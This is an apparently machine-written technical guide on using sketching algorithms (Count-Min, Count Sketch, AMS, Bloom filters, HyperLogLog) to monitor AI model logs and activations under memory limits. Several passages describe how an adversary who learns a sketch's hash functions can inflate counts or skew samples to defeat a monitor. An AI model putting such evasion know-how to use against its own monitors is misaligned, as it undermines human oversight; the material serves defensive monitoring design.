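# Monitoring AI model logs and activations in limited memory with sketching methods

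## What a sketch is and what its guarantee says

A sketch is a small summary of a large body of data from which a program can estimate particular quantities, such as how often an item occurred. The program updates the summary as each item arrives and then discards the item. Usually a theorem limits how far off the estimates can be. According to an introduction in Communications of the ACM, telecommunications was the first field to adopt these methods. Network operators looking for faults and anomalies face many millions of events an hour at each piece of equipment. With a sketch, they can process each event once instead of storing and indexing it, but they have to decide beforehand which questions they will want to ask.

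The sketches that matter most for this subject date from the decade after 1996. Noga Alon, Yossi Matias and Mario Szegedy presented the AMS estimator, named after their initials, at a conference in 1996 and published the journal paper, *The space complexity of approximating the frequency moments*, in 1999. Charikar, Chen and Farach-Colton (2002) introduced Count Sketch, a method for finding frequent items, in *Finding Frequent Items in Data Streams*, which had a journal version in 2004. Cormode and Muthukrishnan (2005) introduced the simpler Count-Min sketch in *An improved data stream summary*. Locality-sensitive hashing, which makes similar items more likely to share a hash value than dissimilar ones, dates from work by Piotr Indyk and Rajeev Motwani in 1998.

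Sketches could summarise two kinds of data that large AI models produce, log records and activations. A log record is one prompt, response or tool call in the log of a model's use. A tool call is a request by the model to run a search, a piece of code or some other program. An activation is the vector of numbers that one layer of the neural network computes for one token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Activations take up far more space than text. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation, at two bytes per number, produces about 1.3 megabytes of activations for every token, while the token itself is only a few bytes of text.

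A monitor is a program, often supported by human reviewers, that checks a model's logs and activations for signs of misuse or malfunction. It may raise an alarm when one prompt suddenly arrives thousands of times, chart how the use of a tool changes from week to week, or keep material for investigators reconstructing an incident months later. A sketch keeps no records, so it is better suited to raising alarms and charting trends than to supporting investigations.

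The theorems about sketches do not depend on what the items are, so they apply to prompts and tool calls wherever their conditions hold. One condition concerns who chose the data and what that person knew, and it is doubtful for a system that strangers can type into.

### Streams, counts and hash functions

A stream is data that arrives one item at a time and that a program reads once. Every stream defines a vector of counts, with one entry for each possible item. *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) represents each arrival as a pair consisting of an item's name and the amount by which its count changes. N is the total count so far. There are far too many possible prompts to store the whole vector, so the program stores a sketch instead.

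Counts can only rise in an insertion-only stream, while in a turnstile stream they can also fall. A log of prompts is insertion-only, but it becomes a turnstile stream if the operator subtracts old records from the totals, for example, to count only the last thirty days.

Most sketches use hash functions. A hash function assigns every possible item a number in a small range, in this case the number of a counter. The assignment looks random, but the same item always gets the same number. In a standard recipe from the textbook chapter *Streams and Sketches*, the program draws two random numbers a and b, computes (ax + b) mod p for each item x, and reduces the result to a counter number. Here p is a prime at least as large as the number of possible items. The program has to store only a and b. Because a and b are random, the values for any two different items are independent of each other, so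 two items share one of w counters with a probability of about 1/w. However, anyone who learns the value of (ax + b) mod p for two items can solve for a and b, and can then predict the value for every other item.

### A sketch with four counters

Suppose that 100 records arrive and contain ten different prompts, A to J, with counts of 40, 20, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2. The sketch is a row of four counters. A hash function assigns each prompt to a counter, and each arrival of the prompt adds one to it. The program keeps two more rows in the same way, each with a freshly drawn hash function. One possible outcome looks like this:

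| | Counter 1 | Counter 2 | Counter 3 | Counter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | A, G: 44 | B, E, J: 28 | C, H, I: 15 | D, F: 13 |
| Row 2 | A, D, I: 50 | C, F, J: 17 | B, H: 23 | E, G: 10 |
| Row 3 | G, H, J: 9 | A: 40 | B, C, I: 32 | D, E, F: 19 |

These rows of counters form a small Count-Min sketch. To estimate how often J occurred, the program looks up J's counter in each row and finds 28, 17 and 9. The true count is 2. All three figures are too high because J collides with (shares a counter with) other prompts. None can be too low, because every arrival of J was added to all three counters. The smallest figure is therefore the closest to the true count, and the program uses 9 as its estimate. For A, the figures are 44, 50 and 40, and the smallest happens to equal the true count.

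Each of the other prompts lands in J's counter with probability 1/4. Averaged over all possible draws of the hash function, J's counter therefore holds a quarter of the other 98 records, an overcount of 24.5. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches twice its average or more with probability at most 1/2, so the overcount in any one row is 49 or more with probability at most 1/2. The minimum over the rows is too high by 49 or more only if every row is. The program drew the three hash functions independently, so this happens with probability at most 1/8.

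The two parameters of the guarantee come straight out of this argument. The error ε limits how far off the estimate may be, here as a fraction of N, and the failure probability δ limits how often it may be further off than that. In symbols, the estimate is never below the true count, and it exceeds the true count by more than εN with a probability of at most δ. The miniature sketch has an ε of about 0.5 and a δ of 1/8, which is useless. But doubling the counters in each row halves ε, and each extra row halves δ. Ten rows of 2,000 counters bring both to about 0.001, however many different prompts arrive. (Cormode and Muthukrishnan's own sizing is slightly more economical.)

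The error bound is a fraction ε of the whole stream, however rare the item is. In a stream of a billion records, an ε of 0.001 allows an overcount of up to a million, even for a prompt that occurred fifty times. The failure probability δ applies to the random choice of hash functions. Once the program has chosen them, repeating a query on the same sketch repeats any error.

The δ in the example also applies only to a single query. A monitor that checks a count after every record needs the estimate to be right at every moment, which Ben-Eliezer and colleagues call a tracking guarantee. They note that almost all streaming problems can meet this guarantee if δ is made small enough to cover all the moments together. This multiplies the memory needed by at most a factor proportional to log n, where n is the number of possible items.

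The minimum is the right choice only while no count is negative. Deleting old records from a log keeps counts from going negative, because nobody can delete more copies of a prompt than arrived. Subtracting yesterday's counts from today's makes some counts negative, and collisions then push counters down as well as up. Cormode and Muthukrishnan take the median of the rows in this case. The median is badly wrong only if about half the rows are, and when a single row is usually right, the chance of that shrinks exponentially as rows are added. Charikar and colleagues also use the median in Count Sketch, which gives every item a random plus or minus sign so that collisions cancel on average. They prefer it to the mean because a collision with one very frequent item can distort the mean.

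Count-Min and Count Sketch are both linear sketches, meaning that each equals a fixed random matrix times the vector of counts. For the miniature sketch, the matrix has twelve rows, one for each counter, and a column for every possible prompt. An entry is 1 if the prompt adds to that counter and 0 otherwise. A matrix times the sum of two vectors equals the sum of the two products, so the sketches are mergeable: adding the sketches of two streams, counter by counter, gives exactly the sketch of the combined stream. A company that runs a model on a thousand machines can keep a sketch on each and add them up at the end of the day, provided that all the machines use the same hash functions. Sketches can also be subtracted, which Charikar and colleagues do to find the search-engine queries whose frequency changed most between two periods, although their method needs another pass over the data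 to identify those queries.

This calculation assumes that the input does not depend on the hash functions. We got 24.5 by multiplying each prompt's count by one in four and adding up the results. Cormode and Muthukrishnan's proof does the same when it takes the counts outside the average, treating them as constants and only the hash functions as random. That step is valid if the input was fixed before the program drew its hash functions, or if whoever chose the input knew nothing about them. But a sender who knows the hash functions can search for a prompt that shares J's counter in all three rows. About one prompt in 64 does, so the sender soon finds one, and sending it 98 times raises the estimate for J to 100. A larger sketch makes the search longer, but the proof still does not apply.

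### The AMS estimator

The AMS estimator is simpler still and shows the same premise most clearly. It estimates the sum of the squared counts, which is the squared length of the vector of counts. Alon and colleagues call this sum F₂. It measures how concentrated a stream is. A hundred different prompts, each sent once, give an F₂ of 100, while one prompt sent a hundred times gives 10,000.

The program draws a random sign, +1 or −1, for every possible item and keeps a single running sum Z, which starts at zero. When an item arrives, the program adds that item's sign to Z. The estimate of F₂ is Z².

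Take two prompts with counts of 3 and 4. Half the time their signs agree, Z is 7 or −7, and the estimate is 49. Half the time the signs differ, Z is 1 or −1, and the estimate is 1. The average of 49 and 1 is 25, which is 3² + 4². In general, write xᵢ for the count of item i and sᵢ for its sign. Then

Z² = Σ xᵢ² + 2 Σ sᵢsⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different items. The first sum is F₂. In the second, each product sᵢsⱼ is +1 as often as −1, so every term averages to zero.

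A single Z² is still a poor estimate of F₂. In the example, it is always 49 or 1, while F₂ is 25. Alon and colleagues therefore keep many running sums, each with separately drawn signs. They show that the average of 16/ε² values of Z² misses F₂ by more than a fraction ε with probability at most 1/8, and that taking the median of about 2 log(1/δ) such averages lowers this probability to δ. For an ε of 0.1, each average requires 1,600 running sums. This error is relative to F₂ itself, unlike the error in Count-Min. The program computes the signs from a short random seed instead of storing them, and the proof requires only that the signs of any four items be independent of one another.

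The proof also needs the signs to be independent of the data, because the average of sᵢsⱼxᵢxⱼ is zero only if the counts can be treated as constants while the signs vary. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, give the extreme case of a turnstile stream in which every count has the same sign as the random sign of its item. Every product is then positive, so nothing cancels. With counts of 3 and −4 and signs of + and −, Z is 7 and the estimate is 49, but the true value is 25. With n items whose counts are all 1 or −1, the estimate is n² and the true value is n. An insertion-only stream has no negative counts, so this exact alignment cannot occur, though other attacks on the estimator work there too.

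### Who chooses the input

An oblivious input is chosen without knowledge of the sketch's random choices. An adaptive adversary chooses later inputs after seeing the sketch's earlier answers or their effects. A white-box adversary can also see the sketch's internal state and its past and present random choices.

*Fast White-Box Adversarial Streaming Without a Random Oracle* (2024) counts an input as oblivious if it was chosen independently of the sketch's randomness, even if an adversary chose the worst possible stream. The ordinary guarantees fully cover such an input. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues describe the adaptive case as a game in rounds. In each round, the adversary sends an item, the program publishes its current estimate, and the adversary uses everything published so far to choose the next item. The adversary wins if any estimate is wrong. The white-box version comes from *The White-Box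 Adversarial Data Stream Model* by Ajtai, Braverman and colleagues (2022). One of their examples is a central server that sends parts of its sketch's state, including random values, to remote users, one of whom is malicious. Merging raises a similar worry, since every machine that contributes a sketch must hold the same hash functions.

The premise can fail even when nobody is malicious. Woodruff and Zhou describe a network operator who reroutes or rate-limits traffic that a sketch flags as suspicious. After that, the data depends in part on the sketch's random choices. The same would be true for an AI company that blocks accounts when a count crosses a threshold, because the blocked users rephrase their prompts or open new accounts. The estimates may well remain accurate, but the theorem no longer guarantees this.

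A deterministic sketch avoids the problem because it has no random choices to learn and its guarantee holds for every possible input. Such sketches exist for some tasks. Ajtai and colleagues point to the Misra-Gries method, which finds heavy hitters, the items whose counts exceed a chosen fraction of the stream. But Ben-Eliezer and colleagues note that any deterministic method of estimating F₂ needs memory proportional to the number of possible items, even when counts can only rise.

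## Deciding whether a sketch is needed and whether it can answer the question

A sketch saves memory, but it gives approximate answers and doesn't keep the records. This is usually a bad choice for the text of AI logs, because text is small. At about four bytes per token, a trillion tokens take up 4 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. A program that reads one gigabyte per second can read all of it in 67 minutes. An investigator who has the files can also ask questions that nobody thought of when the records arrived.

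The 80-layer model described earlier produces 1.31 megabytes of activations per token, about 330,000 times the size of the text. That adds up to 1.31 petabytes for a billion tokens and 1.31 exabytes for a trillion.

Research groups that have stored activations report sizes of this order. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind saved activations to train sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into parts that people can interpret more easily. For Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model, the activations for 8 billion tokens at one point in one layer took up about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes), or 13.7 kilobytes per token. The team saved three points in each of 42 layers, for a total of about 1.7 megabytes per token. This is more than the 1.31 megabytes for the larger model above because the team used four bytes per number instead of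 two and kept three vectors per layer instead of one. The whole project filled about 20 pebibytes of disk. *Llama Scope* (2024), a similar project on a model with 8 billion parameters, reports that a token of text takes 2 bytes and its activation at a single point takes about 8,000 bytes, or 4,096 times as much.

There are three other limits on what a monitor can store. First, the state it keeps for each user adds up. A thousand four-byte counters for each of 100 million users take 400 gigabytes, which is little for a disk but a lot for a program that has to update the counters after every record. Second, the accelerators, the chips that run the model, have at most a few hundred gigabytes of memory each, and the model fills most of it. A model that processes 10,000 tokens per second produces 13 gigabytes of activations per second, so a monitor has to shrink or discard them almost at once.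 Third, a law or a contract may limit how long an operator can keep prompts, or forbid keeping them at all. Cheap disks don't help in that case, and it matters whether a sketch counts as a copy of the data.

### The alternatives

Where an operator may keep the text, keeping all of it is the option to beat. The others give something up.

A random sample keeps whole records, so people can read them and ask new questions later. It also estimates shares very well. If 1% of a billion records concern medical advice, a sample of a million estimates that share with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, and a sample of the same size from a trillion records would have practically the same error. But a sample is poor at finding rare items. If the program keeps one record in a thousand, it has a 95% chance of missing a prompt that occurred fifty times.

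Woodruff and Zhou point out that an adversary can also skew a sample if they learn after each item whether the program sampled it. By always sending a value between the largest one sampled so far and the smallest one passed over, the adversary can force the sample to consist of the smallest values in the stream. Chatbot users cannot normally see which conversations the operator samples, but they may find out if sampled conversations lead to bans.

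Exact counters need one entry for every different item. An operator who wants to know how often the model called each of 500 tools needs only 500 counters, and a sketch would only add errors. Counting a billion different prompts takes more memory, but the table still fits on an ordinary server. With an eight-byte hash value and a four-byte count for each prompt, it takes 12 gigabytes plus some overhead, and the chance that any two prompts share a hash value is only about 3%. The Count-Min sketch from the previous section, with ten rows of 2,000 counters, takes 80 kilobytes, but its estimates may be too high by a thousandth of the stream's length.

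The difference starts to matter when an operator needs many tables. With a billion different prompts a day, a year of exact daily tables takes 4.4 terabytes, while a separate Count-Min sketch for every hour of the year takes 0.7 gigabytes. If a thousand machines each send a sketch to a central server, the sketches total 80 megabytes. Sketches of counts therefore suit fine-grained histories and fleets of machines that report often, but an operator who needs only a single total for the day has little reason to use one.

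Instead of storing activations, an operator can store the text and rerun the model on it when a question comes up. This reduces storage from 1.31 megabytes per token to four bytes but requires more computation. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They add that a hard limit on disk space would favour regeneration, and *Llama Scope* describes generating activations on the fly for a similar reason.

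Both projects needed the whole dataset, whereas a monitor may go back to only a small part of its data. If storing activations costs a tenth as much as regenerating them, recomputing is cheaper as long as investigators revisit fewer than a tenth of the tokens, and if storing costs a hundredth as much, the limit is one token in a hundred. An operator who investigates one conversation in 10,000 should probably recompute. The operator must then keep the text and the exact version of the model, and learns nothing from the activations until someone decides to investigate.

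The remaining alternative is to run a probe on each activation as it is produced and keep only the score. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that predicts one property from an activation, such as whether the conversation is about explosives. For the 80-layer model, a linear probe multiplies the 8,192 numbers of an activation by 8,192 learned weights and adds up the products. This takes almost no computation compared with running the model, which has some 70 billion weights. A two-byte score for every token comes to 2 terabytes per trillion tokens, half the size of the text. But a probe detects only one property and has to be trained beforehand. If it turns out to be unreliable, the operator must recompute the activations from stored text to apply a better one to past traffic.

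To do something that neither of these can, a sketch of activations would have to answer questions that nobody had trained a probe for, when the text is unavailable or rerunning the model would take too much compute. This role is narrower than the volume of activations might suggest.

### A monitoring workflow that keeps the text

*Monitoring LLM Safety with BERTopic* (Prakash, 2026) describes a workflow for finding safety failures in logs. Each record contains the prompt, the response and details such as the time, model version and any safety flags. A language model turns the text into an embedding, a vector of 384 to 768 numbers whose direction reflects the text's meaning. The program reduces each vector to fewer numbers, groups records whose vectors are close together and lists the most characteristic words of each group. People then name the groups, for example "PII leakage" (PII means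 personally identifiable information), and track how many records each group contains over time.

None of these steps uses a sketch, and one would probably save little. Embeddings of 384 four-byte numbers take 1.5 terabytes for a billion records, and the counts for a few dozen groups fit into a few hundred bytes. The most demanding part is the computation on millions of logs. The workflow also depends on text at several points. Reviewers read samples from each group to name it, and Prakash advises keeping representative log lines so that engineers can trace a failure to its cause.

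The article is one practitioner's advice, not an account of a model company's internal practice. Its example clusters 500 records from ToxicChat, a public dataset, and it proposes measures of success but reports no results for them. Its argument against relying on counts alone is still fair, because a privacy leak may contain no obvious keyword and two leaks may share no sentences.

### Memory that no method can avoid

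Some questions need a lot of memory whatever the method. A monitor might well want the exact number of different items in a stream, or the count of the most frequent item, but Alon and colleagues proved that both need memory proportional to the number of possible items, or to the length of the stream if that is smaller.

The proof is short for programs that make no random choices. Suppose that there are n possible prompts and that a program always reports exactly how many different ones have arrived. The first part of the stream contains each prompt from some set once, and there are 2ⁿ such sets. A program with fewer than n bits of memory has fewer than 2ⁿ states, so two different sets, X and Y, must leave it in the same state. Some prompt is in one set but not the other, say in X but not Y. If this prompt arrives next, the number of different prompts stays the same after X but rises by one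 after Y. The program reports the same change in both cases because it starts from the same state, so it must be wrong in one of them.

The same argument applies to the largest count, which is now 2 after X, because the prompt has occurred twice, and 1 after Y, because it has occurred only once. A program in the same state gives the same answer both times, so in at least one case it is off by at least a third of the right answer.

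A program that makes random choices still needs memory proportional to n to find the largest count. Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, explains the proof with two people, Alice and Bob, who each hold a set and want to know whether the sets overlap. Alice runs the streaming program on her set and sends Bob the contents of its memory. Bob continues the run on his own set. The sets overlap exactly when the largest count is 2. A known theorem shows that Alice's message must have a length proportional to n, even if Bob may be wrong a third of the time, so the program's memory must be at least that large. Alon and colleagues add that the bound for the largest count still holds if the program may read the stream a fixed number of times.

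A server has enough memory to meet these bounds for a billion prompts. One bit for each of a billion possible prompts takes 125 megabytes. If the program identifies prompts by 64-bit hash values, the same counting argument gives about 35 bits for each different prompt, or 4.4 gigabytes for a billion. But the bounds do rule out a summary that stays at a few kilobytes while the log grows.

They also apply only to the worst case, and only to exact answers or, for the largest count, close approximations. An approximate count of the different items needs only logarithmic memory. Roughgarden notes that no program with little memory can decide in every case whether some item makes up more than half of a stream. If such an item is guaranteed to exist, however, one stored candidate and one counter are enough to find it. A monitor has no such guarantee, but it can use an approximate threshold. A Count-Min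 sketch with an ε of 0.001 can flag every prompt above 50% of traffic and rarely flag one below 49.9%, if the operator can accept either result for prompts in between.

Whether an item has occurred before is a membership question, which a filter (the Bloom filter is the best-known kind) can answer approximately. A filter always reports an item in the set as present, and it wrongly reports any other item as present with a small probability p. *A Space Lower Bound for Approximate Membership with Duplicate Insertions or Deletions* (2024) lists the known limits on how little memory a filter can use. For a fixed set of n items, every filter needs at least about n·log₂(1/p) bits. With a billion items and a p of one in a million, this is about 20 bits per item, or 2.5 gigabytes in total.

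A counting argument makes the formula plausible. In any one state, a filter accepts about a fraction p of all possible items, and that state can represent only sets whose items are all accepted. The chance that n randomly chosen items are all accepted is about pⁿ. The filter therefore needs about (1/p)ⁿ states to represent every possible set of n items, and distinguishing that many states takes n·log₂(1/p) bits.

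A log changes over time, so its filter has to be somewhat larger than one for a fixed set. *Fingerprint Filters Are Optimal* (Kuszmaul, Liang and Zhou, 2025) proves that a filter supporting insertions and deletions needs about 1.44 more bits per item, which brings the example to 2.7 gigabytes. If the filter has to grow with a set whose final size is unknown, another known bound adds roughly log₂ log₂ n bits per item to the original 20, for a total of about 3.1 gigabytes. A plain list of eight-byte hash values takes 8 gigabytes, so a filter saves between 60 and 70% in these examples. That saving is useful in accelerator memory but hardly worth the trouble on disk. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, checking a billion new prompts against the filter still produces about a thousand false matches.

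### One dangerous record among a billion

Suppose that one record in a billion contains instructions for a weapon, so its count is 1, and the operator has only a frequency summary. Roughgarden notes that the hard cases in the proof for the largest count are streams in which every count is 0, 1 or 2, so they contain no heavy hitters. Count-Min and similar sketches work well on heavy hitters because their error is small compared with a large count. To bring the error below one occurrence in a billion records, each row of the Count-Min sketch would need more than 2 billion counters by the earlier sizing. Ten rows of that size would take 80 gigabytes, several times as much as an exact table.

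The exact table would not help find the record either, because most long prompts occur only once and a count of 1 doesn't show which of them is dangerous. Something has to examine the content, either as the record passes (a probe, a classifier or a human reviewer) or later in stored text.

There are two exceptions. If the operator has a list of dangerous prompts, a filter can hold that list instead of the log, and the program can check each new record against it. A million entries take 2.5 megabytes at a false-positive rate p of one in a million. The filter catches only exact copies. The other exception is dangerous activity that takes many similar requests, such as a thousand accounts sending the same prompt. This activity has a frequency, which a sketch may show.

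### Do sketches protect privacy?

A sketch can fail to protect privacy even though it discards the records. *Cardinality Estimators do not Preserve Privacy* (Desfontaines, Lochbihler and Basin, 2018) shows this for sketches that estimate the number of different items, such as different users. The most widely used is HyperLogLog, which hashes each user's identifier to a string of bits and uses the first few bits to choose a bucket. For each bucket, it stores the length of the longest run of zeros at the start of any user's remaining bits. Long runs are rare, so they indicate that many different users have arrived. A returning user changes nothing, because the hash value is the same.

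This last property makes an attack possible. An employee who wants to know whether a certain person is in the sketch adds that person's identifier to a copy. The person was not in the sketch if the copy changes, and probably was if it stays the same. With the 32,768 buckets that were standard at Google at the time, a sketch of 1,000 users leaves about 97% of the buckets empty, so adding a newcomer almost always changes the sketch. In simulations by Desfontaines and colleagues, adding a newcomer left sketches of this size unchanged at most 5.5% of the time for each of 10,000 simulated targets. If the employee initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the person is in the sketch, an unchanged copy raises that probability to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.055), or about two thirds, by Bayes' rule.

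A sketch that counts more users hides most of them better, but users with unusual hash values stay exposed even among a million others. Desfontaines and colleagues prove that no cardinality estimator can be both accurate and private if its sketches can be merged any number of times without losing accuracy. To avoid counting a user twice after a merge, the sketch has to retain some trace of who was in it. They conclude that these sketches "should be considered as sensitive as raw data".

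*Order-Invariant Cardinality Estimators Are Differentially Private* (Dickens, Thaler and Ting, 2022) reaches a more favourable result under different assumptions. Differential privacy is a standard that limits how much the presence of any one person can change the probability of any output, here by a factor of at most e^ε. (This ε measures privacy, not the error of a sketch.) The paper shows that essentially all the popular estimators meet a slightly relaxed version of the standard unchanged, provided that the hash function is secret and the sketch contains enough different items. For HyperLogLog with 32,768 buckets and e^ε = 2, that means more than 65,536 users. For smaller groups, the program can add invented users and subtract their number from the estimate. It can also ignore a random part of the input to meet the strict version.

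The two results are compatible because they concern different attackers. Desfontaines and colleagues consider an insider who can add identifiers to sketches and has access to many of them. Dickens and colleagues consider a single sketch and an attacker who does not know the hash function, and they say the earlier impossibility result does not apply to that case. An AI company that merges sketches from a thousand machines is closer to the insider case, since every machine needs the same hash function and many employees may be able to read the results.

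The company can add a secret value to every input before hashing it and restrict analysts to merging sketches and reading estimates. Desfontaines and colleagues recommend both but point out weaknesses. Changing the secret means recomputing all old sketches from the raw data, which the company may have deleted. And an analyst who can access the sketches themselves, and knows of several that contain the target, can work out part of the target's hash value by comparing them.

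They leave open whether other kinds of sketch have the same conflict between accuracy and privacy, but a Count-Min sketch clearly reveals some information about which prompts occurred. Its estimates are never too low, so an estimate of zero proves that a prompt never occurred, and a positive estimate in a sparsely filled sketch is strong evidence that it did. Anyone with the sketch and its hash functions can test guesses, such as a name followed by an illness. An operator who has promised to delete prompts after thirty days should therefore not assume that a sketch of them can be kept. It is safer to keep a separate sketch for each day and delete it with that day's log.

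### Matching questions to summaries

The table assumes that the operator knows in advance which question matters. Otherwise, it is better to keep the text, if the operator is allowed to.

| Monitoring question | Suitable summary | Reason or limit |
|---|---|---|
| How often did the model call each of 500 tools? | Exact counters | A few kilobytes |
| Which prompts make up more than 1% of traffic this hour? | Count-Min or another heavy-hitter sketch | The threshold is slightly blurred |
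| What is the highest count of any prompt, even if it is only 2? | Exact table of hash values and counts | Memory grows with the number of prompts |
| Roughly how many different users sent requests? | HyperLogLog or a similar estimator | As sensitive as raw data if insiders can read it |
| Exactly how many different users? | Exact list of identifiers | Memory grows with the number of users |
| Has this exact prompt occurred before? | Filter | At least 2.5 GB for a billion prompts, with one false match in a million |
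| Is this prompt on a list of known attacks? | Filter that holds the list | Catches exact copies only |
| Are many accounts sending reworded versions of one prompt? | Locality-sensitive hashing | Similar wording is easier to match than similar meaning |
| What share of conversations concerns medical advice? | Random sample of records | Misses rare cases |
| Does the model's activation show a property known in advance? | Probe score | Somebody must train the probe first |
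| How similar are today's activations to last week's? | Random projection, or a sample of activations | Preserves distances only roughly |
| Did activations show a property that nobody has thought of yet? | Keep the text and recompute | Needs the same version of the model |
| Is there one dangerous record among a billion? | Check every record on arrival, or keep the data | Its count of 1 does not distinguish it |
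| What happened in a particular incident? | Keep the data | Investigators need the records themselves |

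## Counting repeated prompts, tool calls and users

To count records, a program first turns each one into a key, the string that it hashes. Records add to the same count only if their keys are identical. The sketch does not keep the records, so nobody can recount them later using a different key.

The simplest key is the full text of a prompt. It catches scripts that send the same request repeatedly, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) that people copy from a forum. But a single extra space produces a new key. Many applications also wrap a fixed instruction around text that changes every time, so the full prompts differ even though the instruction repeats. The program can hash the instruction separately to count those repeats.

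A normalised template ignores differences that the operator considers unimportant. The program might convert the text to lower case and replace every number with a placeholder, so that "Refund order 48213" and "refund order 7" share the key "refund order NUMBER". Too much normalising merges requests that should stay separate, such as two questions about a drug that differ only in the dose, while too little counts many variants of the same request separately. No template catches paraphrases, which need the methods of the next section. Counts made under different rules can't be compared, so it helps to store the version of the rules with each sketch.

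A program that counts tool calls by tool name needs a few hundred keys at most, so exact counters are enough. Adding the arguments to the key may produce hundreds of millions of keys. The program then has to write the arguments in a fixed order and drop fields such as timestamps, which would make every call unique. Combining the tool's name with the web domain it contacted gives a number of keys between these two.

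If the key is an account identifier, the program counts the requests from each user. If it adds the number of tokens in each request instead of 1, it counts the total tokens each user consumes. In *A High-Performance Algorithm for Identifying Frequent Items in Data Streams*, Anderson, Bevin and colleagues (2017) mention a similar use of weighted updates in spam detection, where the weight is the number of recipients of an email.

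Worked examples on AI request logs are scarce. ExDataSketch's *AI Token Stream Analytics*, a tutorial for an open-source library, looks for frequent "prompt patterns" in 100,000 simulated requests. It counts labels such as "gpt-4o/chat", which combine a model with a type of request. These counts show which models are popular, but not whether the same prompt arrived thousands of times.

### Count-Min at full size

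A full-size Count-Min sketch works like the miniature one, with d rows of w counters. Cormode and Muthukrishnan set w = e/ε and d = ln(1/δ), both rounded up, where e is about 2.718.

The proof is the same as for the miniature sketch, with e in place of 2. The average overcount in a row is at most N/w, and therefore at most εN/e. By Markov's inequality, the overcount exceeds εN in any one row with probability at most 1/e, and in all d rows with probability at most e⁻ᵈ, which is at most δ.

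Any number b above 1 could replace e. The sketch would then need b/ε columns and ln(1/δ)/ln b rows, so its size is proportional to b/ln b, which is smallest when b = e. Using e instead of 2 makes the sketch about 6% smaller before rounding.

Suppose an operator logs a billion tool calls a day, keyed by name and arguments, and chooses an ε of 10⁻⁶ and a δ of 0.01. The sketch needs 2,718,282 columns and 5 rows, or 13.6 million counters, which take up 109 MB at eight bytes each. The estimate for any given key is too high by at most 1,000, with a probability of at least 99%. This is accurate enough to spot a call that occurred 50,000 times.

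The 99% probability applies to each key separately. If the monitor looks up a million keys, nearly 7,000 of the estimates could exceed the bound on average. To keep all million estimates within the bound with 99% probability, the operator can set δ to 10⁻⁸, which raises the number of rows to 19 and the memory to 413 MB.

The sketch is poorly suited to counting rare calls. Estimating a count of 10 to within 5 requires an ε of 5 × 10⁻⁹, or 544 million columns. Five rows of that width take about 22 GB, while the exact table from the previous section takes only 12 GB plus some overhead for a billion different keys. Four-byte counters would halve the sketch to 11 GB, but that is still too large to justify the errors. The exact table also shrinks if the billion calls contain fewer different keys, while the sketch stays the same size.

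Count-Min can also compare two days' traffic. Cormode and Muthukrishnan multiply the counters of two sketches position by position, add up the products in each row and take the smallest sum. This estimates Σ aᵢbᵢ, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the counts of key i on the two days. Dividing by the product of the two days' total counts gives an estimate of the probability that two random records, one from each day, have the same key. This estimate is never too low, and it is too high by more than ε with probability at most δ.

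These estimates all require a key to look up, and people monitoring logs usually don't know which prompts to check. If counts can only rise, the program can check each key's estimate when the key arrives and keep the key in a short list if the estimate is above the threshold. This isn't enough if counts can also be deleted, because a key can cross a percentage threshold without arriving when the total falls.

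*Finding the Frequent Items in Streams of Data* (Cormode and Hadjieleftheriou, 2009) describes a hierarchy of sketches for this case. For 64-bit keys, the program could keep one sketch for the first four bits, another for the first eight, and so on, sixteen in all. It starts with the sixteen possible values of the first four bits and extends only the prefixes whose estimated counts are above the threshold. A prefix occurs at least as often as any key that begins with it, so the search cannot miss a heavy hitter. The hierarchy takes up to sixteen times as much memory as a single sketch.

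### Count Sketch and the long tail of unique prompts

Count Sketch has the same layout, but the program adds each key's random sign, +1 or −1, to the counters instead of always adding 1. To estimate a count, it multiplies the key's counter in each row by the key's sign and takes the median of the results, which may be above or below the true count.

The typical error in one row of a Count Sketch is the L2 norm divided by √w, where the L2 norm is the square root of F₂, the sum of the squared counts. In Count-Min, the average overcount in a row is at most N/w, where N is also called the L1 norm. The L2 norm is never larger than N and may be far smaller, but it is divided by √w instead of w, so which sketch is more accurate depends on the stream.

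Suppose one prompt occurs 100,000 times among a billion records and every other prompt occurs once. Each sketch has five rows of 1,000 counters and takes 40 KB. In Count-Min, each counter receives about a million of the other records, so the estimate is about 1.1 million for the repeated prompt and about a million for any other. In Count Sketch, the signs of those million records nearly cancel, leaving an error of around 1,000 in either direction. The estimate for the repeated prompt is therefore close to 100,000, and almost all the others are close to zero. Subtracting the expected million from the Count-Min estimates would remove most of the error here, but the results could then be too low.

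*New Algorithms for Heavy Hitters in Data Streams* (Woodruff, 2016) distinguishes L1 heavy hitters from L2 heavy hitters. When most long prompts in a log are unique, a repeated prompt can make up only 0.01% of all records while its count is 95% of the L2 norm, so Count Sketch is probably the better choice for full-text keys. When a few keys account for nearly all traffic, as they may for tool calls, Count-Min is simpler and may be just as accurate.

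Tests by Cormode and Hadjieleftheriou had similar results. Count-Min was accurate only when a few items dominated the data. Count Sketch was accurate in most cases but slowest to update, and it returned the most false positives on the web traffic in their main test.

### Misra-Gries and SpaceSaving

A program that only has to find frequent keys can store a limited number of them with their counts. The Misra-Gries method uses k counters. If an arriving key already has a counter, the program adds 1 to it. Otherwise, the program assigns the key a free counter. If no counter is free, the program subtracts 1 from all of them, discards the arriving key and frees every counter that has reached zero.

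With two counters and the stream A, A, B, C, A, D, the program has a count of 2 for A and 1 for B after three records. No counter is free for C, so the program subtracts 1 from both counts, which leaves A at 1 and removes B. The next A raises its count to 2 again, and D takes the free counter. The final estimate for A is 2, but the true count is 3.

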